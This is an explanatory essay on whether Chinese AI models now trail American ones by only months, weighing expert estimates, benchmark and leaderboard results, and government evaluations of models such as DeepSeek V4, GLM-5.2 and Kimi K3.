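# Has China closed the AI gap with the United States to months? The debate since DeepSeek-R1

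## The claim, and who has estimated the lag

The AI gap between China and the United States is the difference in ability between the best AI models from each country's companies. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, estimated that China was two to three years behind. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, most public estimates have been in months. The size of the gap matters politically because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips partly to preserve its lead, and American officials and companies cite the size of that lead when they argue about regulation.

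### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The obvious comparison was o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained DeepSeek's existing base model, V3, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded each answer for a correct final result and for following the required format. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training made answers with a positive advantage more likely. The team gave this first version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of reasoning, but its accuracy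 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, still rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. To produce R1, the team added examples of readable reasoning, a round of ordinary fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8 per cent on AIME against o1's 79.2. It scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7), and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1 against 47.0). Guo and colleagues took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. They also concede that their filter for leaked test questions cannot catch paraphrases.

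The current version of the paper puts the cost of training at $294,000, assuming $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. That figure excludes the cost of the base model that the training started from.

Opinion shifted quickly. President Trump spoke of a "wakeup call" and the investor Marc Andreessen of "AI's Sputnik moment", according to *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape*. US stocks fell briefly, the think tank CFR wrote a year later. DeepSeek had said that it trained R1 more cheaply and on less advanced chips than Western rivals, and many people had assumed that US sanctions were holding Chinese AI back.

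### What "months behind" can mean

On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5 and o1 scored 75.7, a gap of 4.2 points. This score gap doesn't show how far behind R1 was in time, because models might gain 4.2 points in a fortnight or in a year, depending on how fast they are improving. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), which reports the findings of Stanford's AI Index, also describes a performance lead measured in scores. A lag is the difference measured in time, and it can be measured in two directions.

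The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first had the ability that the follower has now. In late January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, estimated it at three to six months. He said in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* that R1 was "basically comparable" to o1, which had come out about four months earlier. The estimate depends on which version of o1 is used. Sacks was counting from the September 2024 preview, but DeepSeek compared R1 with o1-1217, which dates from 17 December, less than five weeks before R1.

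The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the ability that the leader has now. It can't be measured until the follower gets there. It equals the backward-looking lag only if the follower's future pace equals the leader's past pace. Suppose the follower is 6 points behind, the leader has been gaining 1 point a month, and the follower will gain half a point a month. The backward-looking lag is 6 ÷ 1 = 6 months and the forward-looking lag is 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months. Nearly all the expert estimates are of the backward-looking lag, but governments are most interested in how long a lead will last, which is a forward-looking question.

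The estimated lag also depends on the date from which a model counts. Experts mostly use public release dates because those are the dates they have. But companies may finish models well before releasing them. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so when R1 came out, o1 was still the leading public model even though a stronger American one existed. OpenAI told Fox News at the time that it had "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models". A lag counted between release dates is too short if American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese companies do, and too long if Chinese companies wait longer.

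### Schmidt's revisions

Eric Schmidt has publicly changed his mind about the size of the US lead. In a 2024 Bloomberg interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, he put the United States ahead by "two or three years probably", which he called "an eternity" in his world. He gave the same range in an interview on his website, after his first visit to China in three years.

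In another Bloomberg interview in November, about a new book, Schmidt said he had been wrong in his conviction that China was two to two and a half years behind. He said that in the previous couple of weeks Chinese companies had released models, including Alibaba's Qwen, that rivalled the best American ones, "which I never thought would be possible" (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*). Mao and Patel report in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* that he went further at Harvard that month, describing the United States as falling behind and pointing to China's subsidies and electricity supply. He also thought the chip restrictions had stopped working, saying Chinese firms "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off".

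His article in *The Washington Post* followed on 28 January 2025. According to Xinhua's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025), he called DeepSeek's rise a turning point and urged more American work on open-source AI, more investment in infrastructure, and more sharing of training methods among leading laboratories.

Schmidt had revised his estimate about two months before R1 was released publicly, so R1 can't have caused the revision, though it may have confirmed his new view. For both of his 2024 estimates to be right, China would have had to cover more than two years' worth of American progress in well under a year. More likely, the first estimate was badly off, as Schmidt himself seems to think.

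### The other estimates

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who runs the Chinese startup 01.AI, was already estimating the lag in months at an investors' forum in September 2024, according to NBC DFW. Early in 2025 he gave Reuters a shorter estimate of three months, which OODA Loop relayed in *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months*. Sacks repeated his estimate of three to six months at an industry meeting in June 2025, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House then explained that he had meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. A year later, after leaving office, Sacks gave the United States a longer lead in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

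Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told a CNBC podcast that China was only months behind Western AI (Gülen, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*, 2026). DeepSeek estimated its own position in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V3's successor. Kyle Chan gave a vaguer figure in testimony to the US House of Representatives, published by Brookings.

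| Date | Who | Estimate of China's lag | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Schmidt | two to three years | AI in general | CEOInterviews |
| September 2024 | Lee | six to nine months; about 15 for weaker models | large language models | NBC DFW |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | caught up, or very close | large language models | CEOInterviews |
| January 2025 | Sacks | three to six months | R1 against o1 | Fox News |
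| Early 2025 | Lee | three months | some areas only | OODA Loop |
| June 2025 | Sacks | three to six months | models, not chips | Alper |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | "a matter of months" | Chinese models | Gülen |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | about three to six months | V4 on reasoning benchmarks | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| April 2026 | Chan | several months or more | top models | Brookings |
| June 2026 | Sacks | six to nine months | unspecified | Fox Business |

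Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objects to focusing on the lag. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) places the flagship models of seven Chinese developers behind those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but argues that policy should rest on what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms. A system that can run a cyber campaign on its own is dangerous even if an American one is better. In Remler's view, relative rankings also encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. This is a fair objection to using the lag to judge danger, but it doesn't settle how long the lag is.

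### How much the testimony is worth

Few of these speakers said what they had measured. Sacks did in January 2025, when he compared one pair of models. Lee's estimate of three months applied only to some areas; he thought China had pulled ahead in others, such as the software that runs AI infrastructure. Looking back, he put the lag before R1 at six to nine months, which matches what he had said in September 2024.

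DeepSeek's estimate is the best documented and the narrowest. The company found that V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and inferred a lag of three to six months. It gave no estimate for knowledge, where V4 still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro, or for agentic work, where its internal tests placed V4 between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The US models used for comparison were also becoming outdated. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) already included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in a price comparison on 24 April, just after the release. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* repeated the company's figure but added, "we think it feels further". CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, put V4 about eight months behind, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported.

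Most of the speakers also had something to gain. Sacks used the short lead as an argument against regulation in June 2025 and again in June 2026 ("every month counts"), though his estimate of the lead had grown by three months in between. Lee runs a Chinese AI company. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, holds that they have stayed close through loopholes in export controls and by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. It wants Washington to act on both and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would then be possible. These interests don't make anyone's estimate wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. One is DeepSeek's admission that it trails. Another comes from Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu. Remler quotes him as saying in early 2026, soon after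 Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong, that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening".

The estimates are less independent than they appear. They may rest on only a handful of measurements, and agreement among experts who rely on the same data adds little evidence. When PolitiFact checked Trump's statement that the United States was "leading China by a lot" in January 2026, it countered with experts who spoke of months and with Sacks's figure from the previous June. The Cipher Brief combined DeepSeek's self-assessment with an estimate of about seven months from the research institute Epoch AI. AEI quotes a witness at a congressional hearing who said that Chinese capabilities "are generally considered to be about seven months behind", but the witness was reporting other people's views.

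People with opposed interests, including a Chinese developer and an American official, estimated the lag at well under a year, which makes a lag of several years hard to believe. These estimates don't establish a trend, however. Sacks put the lag at three to six months in January 2025, and DeepSeek gave the same figure in April 2026. If both were right, China had kept pace with the frontier without gaining on it. Sacks then lengthened his range. In July 2026, opinion shifted back after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) again described China as a few months behind.

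### Catching up and inventing

Hassabis qualified his "matter of months" estimate. In remarks quoted in Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*, he said that Chinese companies had shown they could catch up and stay very close to the frontier, but that the question was whether they could "innovate something new beyond the frontier". His example was a new transformer, meaning an advance as big as the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models still use.

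A company that only copies can stay four months behind for years but never lead, because it needs the leader's model to exist first. Sacks saw "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues deny deliberately including OpenAI's outputs in a late stage of V3's pre-training, but acknowledge that the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If such copying explains much of China's progress, the backward-looking lag is a poor guide to what would happen if American companies stopped releasing their best work.

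Nobody seems to have answered Hassabis directly, but V4 is relevant to his question. DeepSeek changed how the model attends to earlier text. Some layers compress the stored record of that text and use only selected parts, while others compress it much more and use all of it. With a million tokens (word fragments) of text, V4-Pro uses 27 per cent of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 used, and a tenth of the memory for that record. DeepSeek also constrained the connections between layers so that signals cannot grow as they pass through, which makes deep networks more stable to train.

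These are real inventions, and Sacks expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's earlier efficiency techniques. But V4 is still a transformer, and the inventions are improvements to that design. They fall short of the standard Hassabis set, though so would most of what American laboratories have released since 2017.

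## What public benchmarks and leaderboards show

Public benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used by developers and outsiders to score models, are a check on the experts' estimates. They measure gaps in scores, not in time. The score gaps between the best American and Chinese models have shrunk a great deal since 2023, but how much this reflects a change in relative ability depends on the test.

### The AI Index

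The most widely cited comparison comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It compared the best American and Chinese models on four benchmarks at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024. The American lead, in percentage points, fell on all four.

| Benchmark | What it tests | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
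|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge of 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and sciences | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | college-level questions that include charts, maps, tables or chemical structures | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | competition-level mathematics problems | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 handwritten programming problems | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The lead held up best on MMMU, which also had the most room for improvement. The highest score was 78.2 per cent on MMMU, compared with 92.3 on MMLU, 97.9 on MATH and 100 on HumanEval.

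Many of these scores come from the developers themselves. Stanford HAI collects them from leaderboards, company papers and product releases, and assumes that the companies report them accurately. It notes that developers' MMLU scores sometimes differ by as much as five points from those that academic researchers later measure. A lead of 0.3 points is much smaller than that, so no one could tell from the MMLU scores which country was ahead.

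A year later, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap "has effectively closed". It cited Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, on which the top American model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

### Why saturation shrinks score gaps

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. As a benchmark approaches saturation, score gaps shrink even if the difference in ability stays the same. The logistic curve, a standard model of test results, shows why. On this curve the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty:

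chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If two models' abilities are one unit apart, then on a task whose difficulty equals the stronger model's ability, the stronger model succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the weaker one 27 per cent, a gap of 23 points. On a task four units easier, the same two models succeed 98 and 95 per cent of the time, a gap of 3 points.

Two OpenAI models show the same effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options per question.

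Saturation can't explain all of the narrowing in 2024, though. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU in 2023. If that was the best American score that year, the best Chinese score was 68.9, about 1.05 units lower on the logistic curve. Had that distance stayed the same while the American record rose to 92.3, the gap would have shrunk to about 12 points. It shrank to 0.3, so Chinese models gained ground on MMLU, whether by becoming more capable in general or by training for questions like these.

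The same calculation makes the progress on MMMU look smaller. Google's Gemini held the record at the end of 2023 with 59.4 per cent, and OpenAI's o1 held it a year later with 78.2, so the best Chinese models scored about 45.9 and 70.1. The American lead fell by 40 per cent in points but by only about a fifth in units of ability, from about 0.54 to 0.43. Both calculations are rough because they treat all the questions in a benchmark as equally difficult.

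Harder tests separate the top models only for a while. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest MMLU-Pro score that Stanford HAI listed, at 84.0 per cent, but o1 wasn't on the list. A year later the list included o1, at 89.3, and the top 15 models all scored 87 or more. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was first with 91.2. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored 87.8, slightly below o1, which was by then more than a year old. The scores are too close together for the order to show much, but it is hardly evidence that China had drawn level.

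Faulty questions also matter more when scores are close, because even a few wrong answers in the answer key can reverse the order of two models that are a point apart. Stanford HAI cites a review by Truong and colleagues (2025) for rates of invalid questions that range from 2 per cent for MMLU's mathematics questions to 42 per cent for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The 42 per cent is probably the share of the 50 most suspicious GSM8K questions that turned out to be faulty, not the share of all GSM8K questions, because the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally has that meaning. A model's score of 97.7 per cent on GSM8K would also be hard to explain if nearly half the questions were invalid.

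### What an Arena score means

Arena, formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena, uses people's votes instead of an answer key. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

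Only the difference between two Arena ratings is meaningful. Under the standard chess formula, a model with a 39-point lead should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 per cent, of the votes between the two. Stanford HAI instead divides the 39 points by the Chinese model's rating and reports a lead of 2.7 per cent. That percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the expected share of votes would still be 56 per cent, but the reported lead would fall to 39 ÷ 2,464, or 1.6 per cent.

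Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions might not notice a 56 per cent win rate. But the top 15 models were only about 46 points apart, and just one of them was Chinese, so 39 points is most of the distance from the top of that list to the bottom. Votes may also suffer from something like saturation. If both models answer an ordinary prompt well, the user has little besides style to judge them on, and a stronger model gets no credit for being able to solve problems that nobody asked about.

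The trend also casts some doubt on the verdict. According to Stanford HAI, R1 trailed o1 by 5 points in February 2025, which predicts a nearly even vote of 51 to 49. The gap fluctuated over the following year and was 39 points in March 2026, wider than when R1 came out. On this measure, China did most of its catching up before February 2025.

The gap between R1 and the top American model depends on the ratings used. The 2025 edition put the American lead in February 2025 at 23 points (1,385 against 1,362, or 1.70 per cent), down from 9.26 per cent in January 2024. The 2026 edition's figure of 5 points comes from ratings with "style control", which adjusts for how an answer's style influences voters. With those ratings, the top American model was o1 instead of one of Google's.

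Developers can also tune models to do well on Arena. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, argue that the rankings can mislead if developers test or swap versions of a model without disclosing it. They also found that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena, so a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to the site. There is no obvious reason this would favour China. The case Stanford HAI mentions involves an American company, Meta, which disputed critics' accusations that it used specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings.

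### Kimi K3

The Chinese model Kimi K3 did well on several rankings in July 2026. Moonshot announced it on 16 July and promised to release its parameters on 27 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4.

K3's most striking result was beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding test, in which people compare web pages built by models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported this result and added that K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking while costing 40 per cent less. K3 also came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks into one score.

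OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol a week before K3, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5 about five weeks before. If K3 had matched both American models in every area, the lag between public releases would have been only weeks.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), argued that they had not. Moonshot had published results for its K3 model on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of these benchmarks, 24 tested either vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None tested long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry as safety concerns, and scaling01 considered none of them a serious mathematics benchmark. The lack of mathematics seems to have mattered, because K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old American model,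 in preliminary results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems.

Even on the benchmarks Moonshot chose, K3 lost to Fable 5 more often than it won. scaling01 accepts that K3's coding was comparable to that of leading American models, and some of Moonshot's chosen coding benchmarks were demanding. The complaint about selection also doesn't apply to Arena or Artificial Analysis, which chose their own tests.

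scaling01 has a separate objection to the Artificial Analysis index. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of its weight, and the company sets the weights by hand without allowing for how difficult each benchmark is or how well it separates models. scaling01 regards the index as a good guide to everyday usefulness and a poor one to general ability. The choice of index makes a large difference: by the blogger's estimates, K3 was about a month and a half behind on this one and about five months behind on Epoch AI's broader scale.

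Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), a preliminary draft, used an earlier version of the index and put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year. That version of the index combined seven tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and two sets of mathematics problems. The later index gives much more weight to agentic work, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

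The rankings only partly supported the Axios headline. K3 led the front-end coding test, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remained ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Axios also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building stronger models, and that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation.

### Bloomberg's 3 per cent

Figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, appear to show the gap closing quickly. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a gap of 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. The June figure was attributed largely to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had reached first place in agentic coding. Moonshot didn't announce K3 until mid-July, so that model can't have contributed.

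In October the figure fell to 3 per cent, from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, which didn't name the benchmark. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 gave the underlying scores in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). On LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and other tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8 per cent of the Anthropic model's score, which rounds to 3. The record-low gap between the two countries therefore seems to be the gap between two models on one benchmark.

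LiveBench is a better choice than many benchmarks because its maintainers periodically add new questions from unfamiliar sources, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. Its scores also run from zero to 100, which makes a percentage difference less arbitrary than on Arena. But scores above 80 somewhat understate the differences between models. On the logistic curve, the gap between 81.1 and 83.4 is equivalent to about 4 points between models that answer around half the questions correctly. And because the questions change, the 15 per cent gap from early 2026 and the 3 per cent gap from September may not come from the same test.

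Robert Lea, the analyst behind the figures, considered DeepSeek's performance comparable to that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading systems but warned that such rankings change. A separate Bloomberg analysis in August, summarised in Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026), found that the top American systems still performed better on benchmarks and that Chinese companies were winning customers on price.

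### Where the best Chinese models rank now

In September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, the company's highest position since R1. Three of the top 15 models were Chinese, according to 凤凰网科技. In early October, Artificial Analysis placed Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi close to the frontier, and some of them above DeepSeek, so which Chinese model ranks highest depends on the leaderboard.

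Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, similarly told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic capabilities but weaker in more demanding reasoning and in using tools. That fits the benchmark results, in which the gap is smallest on tests that the best models have nearly mastered.

The top of the October rankings is already out of date. The October reports do not compare Chinese models with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The gap in December is probably wider than 3 per cent, unless a Chinese developer has since made a similar advance.

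## Estimates of the lag in months, and tests developers had not seen

Converting a score gap into months requires a scale that covers both old and new models, and a record of when the leader reached each point on it. No single benchmark can provide these for long, because models eventually score near its maximum. Epoch AI and CAISI therefore combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together.

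### From scores to months

A score of 40 per cent may mean that the model is weak or that the test is hard. If models that do well elsewhere also score badly on this test, the test is probably hard. CAISI's version of the method uses a logistic curve, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI knows only which tasks each model solved, so it uses a computer to search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results.

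Epoch AI works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. As scaling01 explains, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each benchmark a difficulty (the ability needed to score 50 per cent) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). Models don't need to have taken every test, so the index can place GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 on the same scale even if few benchmarks suit both. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

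Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and it has an ECI of 145.05 in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, with 146.76. It came out on 16 April, 204 days earlier, which makes the lag just under seven months.

This estimate of the lag is less exact than it looks. K2 Thinking's confidence interval runs from 142.80 to 146.99, and Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal. At the bottom of the interval, the first American model clearly ahead would be the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lag would be about seven and a half months. At the top, K2 Thinking would have passed o3 and tied with xAI's Grok 4, so the lag, counted from GPT-5 in August, would be three months. Without the rule about ties, it would be counted from Grok 4 in July and would be four months. A change of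 two points in the score can therefore halve the lag. This calculation also ignores uncertainty in the American scores.

The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. K2 Thinking wasn't China's highest scorer, because Alibaba had released a Qwen3 model with an ECI of 145.26 on 25 July, only 100 days after o3. The lag was a little over three months in July and nearly seven in November. It grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops.

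Epoch AI deals with this by averaging the lag over every day. Since 2023 the average has been seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old. The July lag above is slightly below the minimum, probably because Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results come in. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

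These data end in December 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and late May 2026. This is similar to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The four-month figure is based on a generous rule that counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of recalculations on resampled data. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. The stricter rule gives a similar lag for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released in April 2026 and scored 151.60 points. The first American model to score higher, Gemini 3 Pro, was released five months earlier.

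Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. American companies also don't always release their best models.

### DeepSeek V4 on held-out tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is the best-known attempt to get around developers' training for public tests. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning developers could not train on the tasks. One was PortBench, which CAISI built and in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was a part of the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outsiders may have seen.

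| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
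| PortBench (held-out) | software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |

All three models score close to the maximum in mathematics and nearly tie. V4 is 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench but only 7 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in the same domain.

DeepSeek may have trained for the public tests, which could be part of the explanation, but V4's largest deficit is on a public benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond. That benchmark is hard and requires many steps of independent work, and DeepSeek's own report didn't include it. V4 may be weaker at long, unfamiliar tasks, published or not.

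On the combined scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28 points. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 per cent chance. Differences on single benchmarks are smaller, at least partly because each benchmark mixes hard tasks with some that both models solve easily. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the odds differ by a factor of about five.

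V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own reported scores would put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The company estimated the lag at three to six months.

### Objections to the eight months

Nobody outside CAISI can check the PortBench result, because CAISI keeps the tasks secret. Publishing them would destroy their value as a test, though CAISI has promised a detailed description. In response to the suspicion that it picked unfavourable tests, CAISI says it committed to the set of benchmarks before seeing the results. To rule out a faulty installation, it also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA Diamond. This is good evidence that the question-and-answer tests were run properly, but weaker evidence for the agentic tests, where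 the result also depends on the software around the model and on how much text the model may produce. CAISI admits that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' for such reasons.

CAISI is also part of a government that wants the United States to be ahead. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and thanked President Trump's AI Action Plan. This is a good reason to distrust the press release, but CAISI's later findings don't suggest that it is determined to belittle Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

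CAISI gives its five domains equal weight, but there is no correct weighting. V4 trails badly in cybersecurity, in abstract reasoning and on half of the software engineering tests, but hardly at all in mathematics, where it beat Opus 4.6, then less than three months old, on all three tests. An evaluator who cared only about mathematics would therefore report a much shorter lag, although V4 won by only a question or two on each test.

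Kimi K2 Thinking had a similar profile. In CAISI's tests it scored 93 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, against 82 for Claude Opus 4, but 56 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, against 67. Any single figure for the lag, including one based on the ECI, averages over such differences.

### Later tests, mostly of cybersecurity

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, came closer to the frontier. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of the six-month-old GPT-5.2, and its cybersecurity ability to that of the four-month-old Opus 4.6. Zhipu had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which implies a lag of two months at most. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 and far below Opus 4.8's 61.

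The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six may be partly due to a change in the tests. The results for GLM-5.2 cover four domains and exclude abstract reasoning, in which V4 had done poorly. CAISI also used Zhipu's own prompt for the mathematics problems, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached similar conclusions about cybersecurity with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers 70 short tasks and some longer exercises, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute estimated that leading open models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. It regards the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and thinks its set-up slightly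 underestimates open models. Its tests are also partly secret and Britain is an American ally, so this is not a fully independent check, but British officials have less reason to flatter American companies.

| Evaluator | Chinese model | Ability tested | Comparable US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
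| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | long cybersecurity exercise | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot had released its parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not estimate a lag in months. In the 32-step exercise, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the exercise once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. K3's overall cybersecurity rating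 is based on that benchmark alone, so its confidence interval is wide.

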